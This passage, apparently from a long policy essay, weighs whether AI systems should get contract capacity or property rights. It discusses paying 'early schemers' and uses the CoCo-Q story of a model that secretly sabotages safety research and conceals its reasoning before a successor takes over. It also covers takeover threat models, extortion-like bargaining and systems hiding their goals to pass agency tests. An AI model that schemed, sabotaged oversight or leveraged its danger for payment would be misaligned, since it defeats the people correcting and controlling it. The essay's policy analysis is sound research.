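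It is unclear whether money influences present systems. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. They let the model object to tasks it did not want to do, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice, to see whether this would stop it from lying to them. Claude took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers made the donation. However, the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objections to Fish. This is one experiment with one model, and a later system might care more about money, but the result gives the third premise little support.

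Dangerous systems could acquire wealth even if nobody responded to the incentive, because a capability threshold selects the systems best able to misuse property. Salib and Goldstein describe how a system could turn wealth into power by buying data and computing power for research that improves its own abilities, or by buying weapons and political influence. A sofa shop's chatbot could do little harm with a million dollars, but System C could use the same sum to rent unmonitored servers.

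A rule that gives System C and System D the same rights benefits System C, the misaligned system, more. System D has the goals its developer intended, so it can pursue them with the developer's money and under the developer's contracts. Nobody wants to fund System C's goals, so money of its own would be worth a great deal to it.

### Deals with early schemers

Some researchers would deliberately pay systems like C without waiting for a statute. *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, published by Redwood Research in June 2025, sets out the idea and focuses on schemers too weak to have a good chance of taking control. A system with a good chance would want an enormous payment to give it up. An early schemer expects its developer to replace it soon with a more capable model that may have quite different goals, so it has few better options than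 a deal.

The three researchers count a misaligned system as early if it has no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future. They guess that this chance rises sharply once AI systems can fully automate AI research and development. System C, which would lose an open conflict, probably counts as early.

They illustrate the problem with a story set in 2028. An AI company relies on a model called CoCo-Q, which would like to seize power but knows it would fail. It does most of its work as asked but quietly sabotages safety research where the results are hard to check. It never attempts a takeover. In December the company deploys a more capable successor, CoCo-R, which is also misaligned and eventually takes over. The company might have held CoCo-R back if it had known that CoCo-Q was misaligned.

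A deal with CoCo-Q could have bought several things:

- evidence that it was misaligned, such as a demonstration of reasoning that it could hide from its overseers
- an end to its sabotage, and honest work and advice on safety
- information about security flaws, and about signals that copies of the model could use to collude
- restraint, meaning that it would neither misuse its access nor try to take over the company

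The things a misaligned AI could offer in a trade differ in how easily a buyer can check them. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* finds that evidence of misalignment is easy to verify, while difficult research and a promise not to take over are much harder. Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood Research, also expects most of the benefit to come from information. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, he suggests that a company might offer a billion dollars for convincing evidence of misalignment, if the spending did not make a takeover more likely.

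Since AI systems cannot make contracts, the company would pay a foundation whose trustees represented the system's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the system had kept its side of the deal. If it had, the system could choose any harmless use for the money. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that legal rights would make the deals more enforceable over time but were not strictly necessary. If she is right, people could buy System C's cooperation without giving property rights to every equally capable system, though C would have to trust the trustees.

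Aligned systems would probably get nothing. The three researchers expect that some models will have read about such deals and will offer to make one even though they have never schemed. They write that the obvious response is to pay only systems that really are scheming and can help. System D has no sabotage to stop and no hidden goals to reveal, so it has nothing to offer in return. The researchers leave open the possibility of extending the offer to other systems, either on ethical grounds or to set a good precedent. As a test of eligibility, their proposal is close to the opposite of a capability threshold, because it sets an upper limit on power and excludes aligned systems.

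The *Taxonomy* points out that the opportunity for such deals may be brief. If AI progress is very fast, a company may go almost directly from a model it can control without paying to one that would refuse even 100 billion dollars. Payments can also increase the danger. The payments most likely to help a takeover are those that a system can spend freely and that bring it lasting influence, and property rights combined with contract capacity would come close to giving a system both.

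Finnveden has tried to estimate the benefit of an AI company promising 10 per cent of its equity for payments to AI systems. He starts with a 15 per cent chance that the promise would persuade a given system to cooperate, and halves it because other systems might have cooperated anyway. He guesses that cooperation would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by 17 percentage points in a world where AI systems often hide goals that their developers did not intend. He multiplies by 0.2 because he thinks such a world somewhat unlikely, and by 0.55 because people might discover the problem in some other way. The result is a reduction in takeover risk of about 0.14 percentage points. He warns against taking the figures at face value, but his estimate is modest even though he supports such deals.

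### Whether paying System C is like paying an extortionist

Finnveden also notes that payment can favour the worst systems. Under one scheme he considers, any system that helped people would receive enough payment not to regret helping. A ruthless system willing to destroy humanity to make paperclips would then earn far more than one with an equally strange goal but moral scruples, because the scrupulous system would cooperate for less. In the worst case, he writes, systems might make their own preferences more aggressive to get more money, though he expects future technology could probably detect this.

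A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* raised a blunter objection on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. The commenter said that the proposal broke the rule against negotiating with terrorists, and the more important rule against announcing in advance that you will. The reply was that refusing to pay ransoms works because kidnappers who know they won't be paid have no reason to kidnap anyone, but if an AI system is already misaligned, people are better off with a deal than without one. Another commenter argued that a terrorist uses your own values against you, while someone who merely wants different things is a possible trading partner.

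The comparison therefore depends on whether the danger would disappear if people never paid. Unlike a kidnapper, System C would keep trying to get computing capacity even if it knew that nobody would ever pay it to stop, because the capacity serves its goals. But the reply assumes that the system is already misaligned. A statute would be public before developers trained the next generation of models, which would probably learn about it from their training data. A system that presented itself as a threat because the law rewarded threats would be much closer to an extortionist.

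Contract capacity would let System C sell something people wanted, such as managing their servers, but would not by itself give it any money. Ordinary contract law also lets people cancel agreements they made under an improper threat, so the other party could challenge a contract that paid System C only to refrain from an attack. The extortion objection is therefore stronger against private deals that pay for restraint than against a statute that permits ordinary trade.

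Few people defend making threats against AI systems. When a LessWrong commenter suggested making a failed rebellion as bad as possible for the system, someone replied that this was immoral and "an extremely bad idea". Another commenter quoted the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who warns that threats between powerful agents are a very salient source of extreme destruction. The commenter added that threatening AI systems would make people the terrorists, since a system could reasonably adopt its own policy of ignoring threats. Finnveden also advises against such threats.

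### Salib and Goldstein's reply

Salib and Goldstein accept that private rights could eventually allow AI systems to gather enough resources to overpower humanity. They first reply that a system would have reason to keep the peace unless it could win while losing almost nothing. Its weapons would have to be cheap, leave the world's resources intact, and work before anyone could respond. Otherwise, people facing defeat could destroy what the system wanted, as retreating armies have burned their own crops.

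Such a system would also have to gain nothing from trade. Salib and Goldstein expect this to be true only of an enormously powerful system, because the more a system can do with its time and computing capacity, the more it gains by leaving less valuable tasks to people. Greater power might even remove a cause of conflict. For example, a system competing with people for scarce energy might help to build fusion reactors.

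They argue that rights matter only for systems of moderate power, because a high-power system does not need them and a low-power one would remain controllable even with its own money. In their model, moderate-power systems attack if they have no rights, so conflict is "practically assured". Granting rights therefore cannot make conflict more likely, and at worst delays it.

A delay could still make things worse. People might have defeated the system at first, at great cost, and then decided not to build any more like it. If it spent the delay gathering resources, they might face an attack that they had no hope of surviving. Salib and Goldstein conclude that rights increase the risk only if three conditions hold together:

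1. The system has moderate power when it receives rights.
2. It can use its rights to increase its power meaningfully.
3. Its power grows so much that it becomes a high-power system, with nothing significant to lose from an attack and nothing to gain from trade.

Salib and Goldstein think the law could prevent the second and third conditions by attaching duties to the rights. A statute could forbid AI systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence. It could even forbid them to get better at certain tasks that people still do best, so that people would still have something to sell. To make these rules enforceable, the law might require systems to report to regulators, log how they use computing power, and hand over copies of their weights. Salib and Goldstein would also deny them any right to copy themselves or a comprehensive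 right to privacy. In their view, these duties depend on rights, because a system with rights has something to lose if it breaks the rules.

Ordinary damages for secret self-improvement would be too low, because the system might not have harmed anyone yet. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how much the violation would help a system trying to become ungovernable. They concede that excessive penalties would make ordinary trade impossible.

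People could also preserve the balance by strengthening their own position. Even a shutdown mechanism that worked only some of the time would make an attack riskier. So would an emergency system for crippling advanced chip production, which would hurt AI systems much more than people.

Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late. The best argument they find against an early grant is that it could be irreversible, because people who had come to rely on AI systems as trading partners might never agree to get rid of them. They answer that people would need to do so only after something very frightening, such as a failed attempt to overthrow human control, and that the public would then unite. An early grant would also be a more convincing signal to stronger systems, because people would be sharing gains with a weak system when they could have kept everything it produced.

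### How well the reply holds up

Much depends on Salib and Goldstein's claim that conflict is practically assured if AI systems have no rights. They model all AI systems as one player, and a particular system may behave differently. CoCo-Q, an AI system in a fictional story, is misaligned, plans strategically and has no rights, but it never attacks because no opportunity is worth the risk of being caught. A fictional story that ends in a takeover by another model hardly shows that withholding rights is safe, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a system might wait to plan a better attack. Still, System C is in much the same position as CoCo-Q, and it could reach the end of its working life without conflict.

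Other misaligned systems might have no interest in a takeover. The *Taxonomy* describes "reward seekers", which could be satisfied with very little and have little ambition to take over. Finnveden notes that systems concerned mainly with the near future also pose less risk. He puts the probability of a takeover at about 50 per cent even in a world where AI systems often hide goals their developers did not intend, and at roughly 20 per cent overall. Attempts could be more common than successes, but these guesses are far from near certainty.

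Giving rights to a moderate-power system could lead to a much worse conflict than the one the rights were meant to prevent, which might never have happened anyway. Let *q* be the chance of conflict with the system if it has no rights. Let *r* be the chance that rights allow it to become a high-power system and attack, in a conflict *k* times as bad. Assume, in Salib and Goldstein's favour, that rights prevent all other conflict. Rights then reduce expected harm only if *r* × *k* is less than *q*.

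If the later conflict would be ten times as bad, rights are worthwhile as long as *r* is below 10 per cent when *q* is 100 per cent, below 5 per cent when *q* is 50 per cent, and below 1 per cent when *q* is 10 per cent. Nobody knows these numbers, but Salib and Goldstein's conclusion that rights are significantly more likely to help than to harm is sound if *q* is high and becomes doubtful as *q* falls.

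The claim that rights are harmless for low-power systems is true partly by definition, because any system that rights would make dangerous counts as moderate-power from the start. It therefore doesn't help a legislator classify a real system.

The proposed duties would work better against small violations than large ones. A court can take no more than a system owns and can expect to earn. The threat of losing all of that might stop System C from secretly buying extra computing power, but probably not from taking a final step that would put it beyond the reach of any court. Regulators would therefore have to catch violations early. System C could also pay a person to buy what it was not allowed to buy. A rule against self-improvement without human oversight would do little if the people overseeing it profited from a more capable system.

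The answer to the point-of-no-return worry assumes the danger would be visible. A failed uprising would unite the public, but a system quietly accumulating wealth might alarm nobody until it was too late. The answer also conflicts somewhat with Salib and Goldstein's argument against a bare right not to be shut down, which they reject partly because AI systems would expect people to revoke it. Trade does give people a better reason to keep their word, because they lose money if it ends. But a system that knows people will override its rights in an emergency will trust those rights less.

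### Four designs applied to Systems C and D

A legislature that took the reward objection seriously could keep the capability threshold, give all AI systems contract capacity early, set a limit that tightens as a system becomes more dangerous, or base eligibility on what a system does or discloses. The table lists conduct and disclosure separately because they lead to different results.

| Design | System C | System D | Behaviour it encourages |
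|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Qualifies | Qualifies | High scores from systems that want money, low ones from developers that want to keep control |
| Early grant to all | Qualifies | Qualifies | None in particular, because there is no threshold to reach |
| Limit that tightens with danger | Small contracts only | Small contracts only | Low scores |
| Good conduct | Qualifies unless someone catches it misbehaving | Qualifies | Good behaviour when someone may be checking |
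| Disclosure of unintended goals | Qualifies if it confesses | Does not qualify | Confessions, whether true or false |

An early grant removes the incentive to build or display dangerous abilities, but it does not limit wealth, since System C would get property rights sooner and have longer to use them. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the best time for a grant might be as soon as AI systems can use their rights to their own benefit. This is still a test of ability, so it is not quite a grant to every system, but a system might pass it well before becoming dangerous. Such a threshold would weaken the second premise of the objection more than any measure of power could.

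A limit that tightens as systems become more dangerous addresses wealth directly, but it reduces the gains from trade for the systems that most need a reason to keep the peace. If a cap on contract size cut the gain from each sale in Salib and Goldstein's model from 3 to 1, trade would need 5,001 sales instead of 1,667 to be worth more than an attack. A legislature could avoid much of this loss by restricting what a system may buy rather than how much it may earn. System C could then earn as much as anyone would pay it but could not spend the money on weapons, and System D would lose almost nothing.

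Good conduct is an attractive criterion because it appears to treat the two systems fairly. System D qualifies by doing its job. System C also qualifies if it behaves well, and the prospect of losing its capacity gives it a reason to keep doing so. But CoCo-Q would have qualified too, because nobody noticed its sabotage. One LessWrong commenter suggests that a company could announce that it will pay systems well if a later investigation shows that they passed up opportunities for sabotage. System C could earn this reward without revealing its goals, and System D could earn it too. This could work for payments, which can wait for the investigation, but not as a condition for contract capacity, because the other party needs to know whether the contract is binding when it is made.

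Disclosure would give people the information they most want from System C, but rewarding confessions can encourage the wrong behaviour. Transformer describes a hypothetical offer of 5,000 dollars for each piece of verifiable evidence of past scheming, which might give a model a reason to scheme and keep the evidence. Salib told the magazine that confessing could also leave the system worse off, because its developers might then modify it or keep it out of use. The *Taxonomy* suggests telling every model to negotiate as if it were misaligned, so that taking part reveals nothing until the model accepts a deal. That would make it safer for System C to consider an offer, but System D would still have no rights because it had nothing to confess.

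A legislature could instead make alignment the criterion, and admit System D but not System C. This would stop the law from rewarding dangerous goals, but it would give capacity to the system that needs it least and leave System C with the same reasons to hide. Above all, the criterion requires a test that can tell the two systems apart even when System C is pretending to be aligned. A developer with such a test could find System C and retrain it, so nobody would need to make a deal with it.

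## Agency as the criterion

A legislature could consider whether an AI system is the kind of thing that can be a party to a contract at all, regardless of how powerful it is or whose goals it pursues. The usual explanation for why a sofa cannot make a promise is that it lacks agency, because it has no goals to act on.

### What a party to a contract has to do

Suppose a coffee grower agrees in January to ship beans in March. She must intend to commit herself, or at least behave as if she does, since courts judge intention mainly from what people say and do. In March she must still be there, remember the promise, and choose to ship the beans even if someone else has offered more. A court can make her pay if she breaks the promise, so wanting to keep her money gives her a reason to keep it.

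It is hard to see how a contract could influence a party that lacks these abilities. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, recalls that the legal scholar John Chipman Gray doubted the point of placing a legal duty on a thing that can neither understand the law nor act on it. Solum notes that the law could make a tree liable for the damage from a falling branch, so that somebody calls the tree trimmers. That works only by giving a person a reason to act, and anyone who wanted a contract about the tree would do better to make it with that person. Legal rights are easier to give to things, as Roman law did with temples and medieval law did with churches, because a guardian can enforce them, but a contract also brings duties.

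Salib and Goldstein's proposal also requires agency alongside capability. They expect rights to reduce conflict if AI systems behave rationally, meaning that the systems follow incentives in light of their goals. A system that did not care about future trade would have no reason to keep the peace to preserve that trade. They also describe the advanced systems they have in mind as at least as agentic as humans and able to carry out complex plans over long periods.

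### Two meanings of agency

AI researchers and lawyers use the word differently. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, take their account of the researchers' meaning, which they call the "capabilities" sense, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues. A system is an agent in this sense if it has enough of each of the following:

- intelligence, meaning the ability to solve problems
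- ways to influence its environment
- goals that are persistent and well defined enough for it to use its other abilities to achieve them

A system can be very intelligent but have very little of the other elements of agency. Bengio proposes building such a system, which he calls Scientist AI, to get most of the benefits of advanced AI without the dangers of systems that act on their own. Nobody would have a reason to bargain with Scientist AI, because it would want nothing. A capability threshold might still give it contract capacity, but an agency test would not.

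The legal and philosophical sense of agency includes all of this and adds a capacity to take moral responsibility. That may require sensitivity to right and wrong or, in Kant's terms, the capacity and drive to act in accordance with the moral law. Alexander and Simon, a human rights lawyer and a philosopher, think a state should look for this kind of moral agency before it recognises an AI system as a natural person, the status human beings have. Their list of possible criteria also includes a persistent identity and the ability to make and keep promises. They judge that present language models do not meet the leading criteria.

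Natural personhood brings much more than contract capacity, including fundamental rights that no state may revoke. Alexander and Simon point out that companies can make contracts too, and that the conditions for creating a company depend on what lawmakers find desirable and expedient. A statute on contract capacity could therefore adopt only part of their list. It should obviously require the ability to keep promises. The case for requiring moral responsibility is weaker, because contract law does not require good character. A dishonest tenant can sign a binding lease, for example, which protects the landlord.

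Alexander and Simon require more than agency for safety reasons. They think systems without moral autonomy are less likely to develop moral behaviour on their own. But they accept that such systems might become more hostile if the law denied them a status they wanted, a concern close to Salib and Goldstein's reason for granting rights.

Hubbard (2011), in *Do Androids Dream?*, proposes a test that falls between the two senses. An artificial entity would have a right to personhood if it could engage in complex thought and communication, had a sense of itself and cared about achieving its own plan for its life, and could live in a community with other persons. That community can be based on mutual self-interest alone, so a system that kept its bargains only because it profited from them could pass.

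### Conditions for AI personhood

The computer scientist Francis Rhys Ward (2025) argues in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that an AI system must have agency, theory of mind and self-awareness to be a person, though these may not be enough. He tries to state these conditions in terms that researchers could test. He is concerned with personhood in the philosophical sense, but much of what he describes also matters for making a contract.

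He defines agency in two ways that he considers essentially equivalent. A system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it as having mental states such as beliefs and goals, or to the extent that it robustly adapts its behaviour to achieve coherent goals in a range of general environments. Neither definition requires deciding whether the system really has a mind.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, to others. Ward connects it with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of communication, in which a speaker means something only if she intends her audience to recognise what she is trying to do. Offers fit this account well. A grower who mutters a price to herself has offered nothing, and a buyer who overhears her has to work out whether she meant it for him.

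In Ward's account, self-awareness has four parts: knowing facts about oneself, knowing that those facts apply to oneself, learning about one's own states from the inside, and stepping back to evaluate and change one's own goals. Ward illustrates the second with the philosopher John Perry's story of seeing that a shopper is leaving a trail of sugar and only later realising that he is the shopper. A contracting party needs this kind of knowledge, because a system that knew the supplier must deliver in March, but not that it was the supplier, would not know that it had to deliver.

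Ward finds the evidence on language models "surprisingly inconclusive". They perform a wide range of tasks at a human level, and further training can make them better at pursuing goals, but irrelevant features of a prompt may change their behaviour. They beat humans on some theory-of-mind tests, but the results depend heavily on the wording and on the model's training. They answer questions about themselves, such as when their training data ends, better than chance but much worse than people. There is some evidence of introspection, since models trained to make risky decisions could describe this tendency although nothing in the training data mentioned it. Ward found no tests of whether a system can evaluate and change its own goals.

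Much of this evidence comes from models of GPT-4's generation. The agents' persistence in the Hugging Face incident is much better evidence of robust adaptation, though only within one kind of task. It gives little indication of whether they would pursue a consistent goal elsewhere.

Contract capacity probably does not require the ability to examine and revise one's own goals, which researchers have not tested. People sign leases every day without examining their values. An ability to revise its goals could even make a party less dependable, since a system that bargained for computing time in January might have no use for it by March. People change their minds too, but a court can still take their money. A court would have the same leverage over an AI system only if the system still wanted something the court could take away.

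### Solum's trustee

Solum's essay contains a thought experiment about how much of this a legal actor needs. In a trust, a trustee holds and manages property for a beneficiary, on terms set by the person who created the trust. Solum imagines software taking over the trustee's work in three stages. At first it places investments, sends payments and files tax returns, while a human trustee makes the final decisions. Later it invests better than people do, so those who create trusts begin to require the trustee to follow its advice, and one human signs papers for thousands of trusts. Finally, someone names the program itself as trustee to save the human's fee.

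One objection is that nobody could hold the program responsible for its mistakes, because it has no money and cannot go to prison. Solum replies that it could buy insurance against careless errors, perhaps more cheaply than a human could. Insurance would not cover deliberate theft, but the program he imagines cannot steal, so there is no theft to deter. He admits that this reply is less convincing if punishment is meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve, since it makes little sense to say that such a program deserves anything.

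Another objection is that a trustee must exercise judgement, not just follow rules. A program told to invest in bonds of the Imperial Russian government might go on buying them after the revolution because the price was low. A trustee may also have to balance the needs of two beneficiaries fairly, or decide when to settle a lawsuit. People setting up trusts could avoid some of these problems by writing simple terms and naming a human to step in when trouble came. Solum rejects the idea that this human would be the real trustee all along. If a friend managed a trust for years on the understanding that a lawyer would take over if there was a lawsuit, and no lawsuit came, nobody would say that the lawyer had been the trustee.

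None of these arguments depends on whether the program feels anything. Solum leaves the question of consciousness to a separate scenario, in which an AI system claims constitutional rights for its own sake. A trustee only has to do the job, but that would include hiring lawyers and buying insurance, so the program would need something very like contract capacity.

The example also shows that a party does not always have to be capable of responding to sanctions. Insurance can compensate the victim of a breach, and a party that cannot feel temptation does not need deterring. But this depends on the program having no wants of its own, and Solum notes that a more sophisticated system might commit crimes on its own initiative, for instance by collecting inside information from other AI systems. His defence of the trustee therefore applies best to an insured program with a narrow job and hardly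 any agency, and it does little to reassure anyone making a contract with System C.

### Consciousness as a rival criterion

Some people would base contract capacity on what a system experiences rather than what it does. Alexander and Simon report that many experts consider sentience (the capacity for feelings) or consciousness (having experiences) necessary, or even sufficient, for natural personhood.

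Sentience fits existing law badly as a test for contract capacity. A company can make a contract without having feelings, while a mouse has feelings and cannot make one. Alexander and Simon observe that many states protect animals as sentient beings without treating them as persons. They also draw on John Locke, for whom a person is someone others can hold to past actions and promises because the same person persists over time. Feelings alone do not make a being accountable in this way.

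A related view bases legal status on what a system is, though not necessarily on whether it has feelings. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates and can dissolve, from non-fictional persons, such as human beings, whose status the law only recognises. Lawmakers can give fictional persons whatever rights are convenient, but must consider what non-fictional persons deserve, given the kind of being they are. They tentatively favour recognising a small class of future systems with sufficiently human-like abilities as non-fictional persons, and would leave current systems as objects.

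They argue from the need to keep the law consistent and avoid assuming that AI systems will be sentient. They expect trouble when people want to marry companion robots, leave them money or set them free, since no one can do these things with an object. Halfway solutions seem worse to them. They cite slave law, which treated people as persons for some purposes and as property for others, as an example of how badly such a mixture can end.

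If Alexander and colleagues are right, a statute that gave only contract capacity would be the wrong way to treat the most human-like AI systems. But their examples are less troubling for a limited statute. Nobody has to decide whether a robot can marry before enforcing a bargain over computing time. And slave law degraded people whose nature was not in any real doubt, whereas nobody can yet establish the nature of an AI system.

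Salib and Goldstein do not make consciousness a condition for AI rights because there is no agreed theory of it. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough for a being to matter morally or whether the being must also feel pleasure and pain. Scientists disagree about what produces consciousness. Their proposals include the flow of information in the mind, quantum effects in the brain, and the relation of a physical body to the world. Some theorists think consciousness is an illusion. A legislature that chose the wrong theory might deny protection to systems that suffer. Salib and Goldstein add that people seldom make sacrifices out of kindness to grant rights, as factory farming shows, but might grant rights that make people safer. Those rights would also benefit any AI systems that turned out to have experiences.

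They are right that behaviour, unlike consciousness, is directly observable, but their model depends on goals, which an observer has to infer from behaviour. Anyone who watched System C while it was hiding its aims would see a diligent server manager. This uncertainty is smaller than it is for consciousness, and researchers can reduce it by experiment but not eliminate it.

### The corporation analogy

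Companies are the obvious precedent for a contracting party without a mind. Salib and Goldstein describe companies as intelligent, misaligned, goal-seeking agents that are not human and already hold the rights the two propose for AI. Ehrett's critical appraisal of AI personhood, *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), also names the rights of corporations as one line of legal authority that supporters might use.

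When a company signs a lease, though, its directors decide to sign, its staff remember to pay the rent, and its shareholders lose money if a court awards damages. People supply everything the coffee grower supplied for herself. For this reason, Solum does not think the law's acceptance of companies as trustees settles the question for AI. He suggests that a company may be only a placeholder for its shareholders' rights, though he says this is controversial. Alexander and colleagues make a similar point about the rivers and religious idols to which some legal systems have attached legal persons. The law appoints people to act for the river or idol, and they lend it their "will and agency".

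The analogy with companies therefore shows that a contracting party needs neither consciousness nor a body, but not that it can do without somebody to make its decisions. Solum points out that an AI system would have owners and programmers, so it may differ less from a company than it seems to. That is a good reply for System A, which acts for a shop, but the shop is already the party to its contracts. System C acts for ends that its owner never chose, so no person makes its decisions. If it is to be a party, its own agency has to take the place of a company's directors.

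The analogy also leaves out a safeguard. The people who run a company can refuse an instruction, resign or go to the police. None of the agents in the Hugging Face incident alerted OpenAI.

### Applying an agency test

Ward's two definitions would work differently in court. Under one, a system is an agent if it is useful to describe it as having goals, which depends on who is describing it and why. A chess player may find it useful to say that a program wants her queen, but a judge would be unlikely to let the program sign a lease for that reason. An examiner could test whether a system meets the other definition by giving it a long task, blocking its usual route, changing the setting and the wording, and checking whether it was still pursuing the same goal weeks later. To learn whether penalties would affect the system, the examiner could have it make small commitments and vary the penalty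 for breaking them.

A system's statements about itself would be weak evidence of agency. As Solum remarks, it would be easy to write a program that demanded its emancipation under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States. Evidence from the system's internal workings would be better, but Alexander and Simon describe the science of interpreting neural networks as still in its infancy.

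A simple system would struggle to fake agency, because agency mostly consists of pursuing a goal for months through changing conditions. An agent could more easily hide which goal it was pursuing, or appear more passive than it was. An agency test would also share a fault with capability thresholds, because it would give developers who wanted their systems to qualify a reason to make them more goal-directed. Ward notes that arguments about catastrophic risk from AI often start from goal-directed behaviour, which can give a system reasons to seek power and avoid shutdown.

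The examiner would also have to decide what to test. Ward wonders whether every copy of a model's weights would be a separate person, and whether a little further training would make a copy a different person. Alexander and Simon contrast the single underlying model with billions of short-lived instances running on different servers. They think identity might be easier to certify in a robot whose internal hardware held its memory, did all of its thinking and no other system's, and could not be backed up. System C falls between these cases. It has run for months in one job, so an official could treat that deployment, with its accumulated memory, as the party, but its operator could copy it the next day.

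A court usually considers whether an AI system has enough agency to make a contract only after a dispute has begun, which is too late to help the other party decide whether to sign. A regulator could test systems in advance, as long as the result lapsed when an operator changed the system's memory, tools or training.

The regulator would then face the problem that agency comes in degrees. Ward's phrase "to the extent that" allows for degrees, but they do not fall on a single scale. A program that plays Go may pursue its goal consistently in one narrow environment, while a language model can handle almost any subject, but a detail can divert it from its goal. Legal status tends to be all-or-nothing. Solum found no category of limited trustee in existing law, so anyone who may manage the simplest trust may also manage the most complicated one. Alexander and colleagues quote a New York judge's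 view that there is no in-between position of personhood.

A legislature could instead require only as much agency as a particular contract needs. A party selling a sofa may need to pursue its goals for only a few minutes, while a party to a five-year supply agreement must still be pursuing them in five years. This would be a form of partial capacity, and it would require a separate measurement of agency for each kind of contract.

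### The four systems under an agency test

System A fails the agency test because it has no goals beyond the conversation. System B is intelligent enough, and its user can give it the tools, but what it says it wants depends on the order of the options, so it does not show persistent goals. It would probably fail too, although it might be inconsistent only when answering questions about itself and still be able to pursue a task steadily. A compute threshold might have admitted both systems.

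Systems C and D both pass, because each works for months towards steady goals. System D is an agent even though its developer chose its goals, just as an employee who loyally pursues an employer's goals is an agent. Ward's definition concerns whether goals are coherent, not where they came from. System C did not choose its goals either, since it acquired them by accident in training.

Requiring moral responsibility as well would seem to favour System D, but doing what a developer intended is different from taking responsibility for it. The developer may have intended an obedient system with no grasp of right and wrong. On a strict Kantian view, perhaps neither system would qualify. System C could also give the same answers as System D if an examiner asked about its duties to other people.

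## Stable preferences as the criterion

A system can pursue goals well enough to pass an agency test and still be a poor party to a contract if it stops wanting what it bargained for. Suppose a developer promises an AI system a thousand hours of computing time in March if it spends January and February reporting flaws in its own behaviour. The system has a reason to accept in January only if it already wants those hours. It must still want them in February, or the threat of losing them won't make its reports more thorough. In March it must want them enough to claim them if the developer refuses to provide them.

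The choice also has to be the system's own. If a developer trains a system to accept any offer and then contracts with it, the developer is in effect bargaining with itself.

### Properties that an examiner could test

A statute could require stable preferences, meaning choices that stay consistent across wordings, contexts and time. An examiner could check four properties:

- **Transitivity:** a system that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
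- **Invariance to wording:** the system makes the same choice when the examiner rephrases the question or lists the options in another order.
- **Persistence:** the system makes the same choice next month, and makes it whether it is writing code or answering a customer.
- **Willingness to pay:** the system gives something up, such as money or effort, to get what it says it prefers.

A party without transitive preferences can spend all its money on trades that each look like an improvement. Imagine a system with 30 credits and an hour of computing time. It prefers a say in its own retraining to the computing time, a donation to charity to a say in its retraining, and the computing time to the donation. It will pay 2 credits for each swap to something it prefers. After three swaps it has the computing time again and 6 fewer credits, and after fifteen it has no credits left.

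| Trade | The system gives up | The system gets | Credits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computing time and 2 credits | A say in its retraining | 28 |
| 2 | The say and 2 credits | A donation | 26 |
| 3 | The donation and 2 credits | Computing time | 24 |

After three trades the system has the same hour of computing time and 6 fewer credits. After fifteen it has no credits. A system with a fixed ranking of the three goods would pay for at most two swaps, because it would then have its favourite.

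A system that always chose the option listed first could lose its credits even faster, since a trader would need only two goods and could list the new one first each time. A system that remembered its earlier trades might detect the pattern and stop, but the trader could start a new conversation or approach another copy.

### Experiments with forced choices

The best-known evidence that language models have coherent preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 23 models on a list of 500 outcomes. The researchers showed each model two outcomes, for example receiving a kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders and combined the answers to get the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

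They then looked for a single scale of values that would explain these probabilities. In their statistical model, the value of an outcome *x* varies randomly around an average μ(x) with a spread σ(x), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If *x* has an average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.3, and *y* has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.4, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The better one set of values fits all of a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

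The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one in the table, compared with 25 per cent if every choice between two outcomes were made by coin toss. The largest models were also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and more than 60 per cent of the time they named the option they valued most.

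A hostile trader, however, would search for cycles instead of picking triples at random. A list of 500 outcomes contains about 20.7 million triples, so even if only 0.1 per cent of them were cyclic, there would be about 20,000 cycles to find. Many of these would probably involve outcomes that the model valued almost equally, so it would pay little to swap them.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys and varied only the presentation. In some runs they reversed the order of the answers, and in others they asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. All five models changed their answers significantly, often by more than the typical difference between countries when people answered the same questions.

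Mazeika and colleagues had inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues also repeated this test, asking GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side, GPT-4o again ranked the countries unequally. On a scale with a neutral fifth point, it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

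Khan and colleagues infer that models construct such answers to fit the format of the question. Another possible reading is that GPT-4o was trained to deny favouring any country. Mazeika and colleagues had warned that it might do so if asked outright, and its developer had an obvious reason to train it that way. On either reading, an examiner testing whether a system valued computing time above money might get a different answer if the form had a box for "no preference".

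### Choices in different settings

AI systems usually make choices while doing another task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. They collected more than 1.2 million choices across this experiment and a companion one on opinions about countries.

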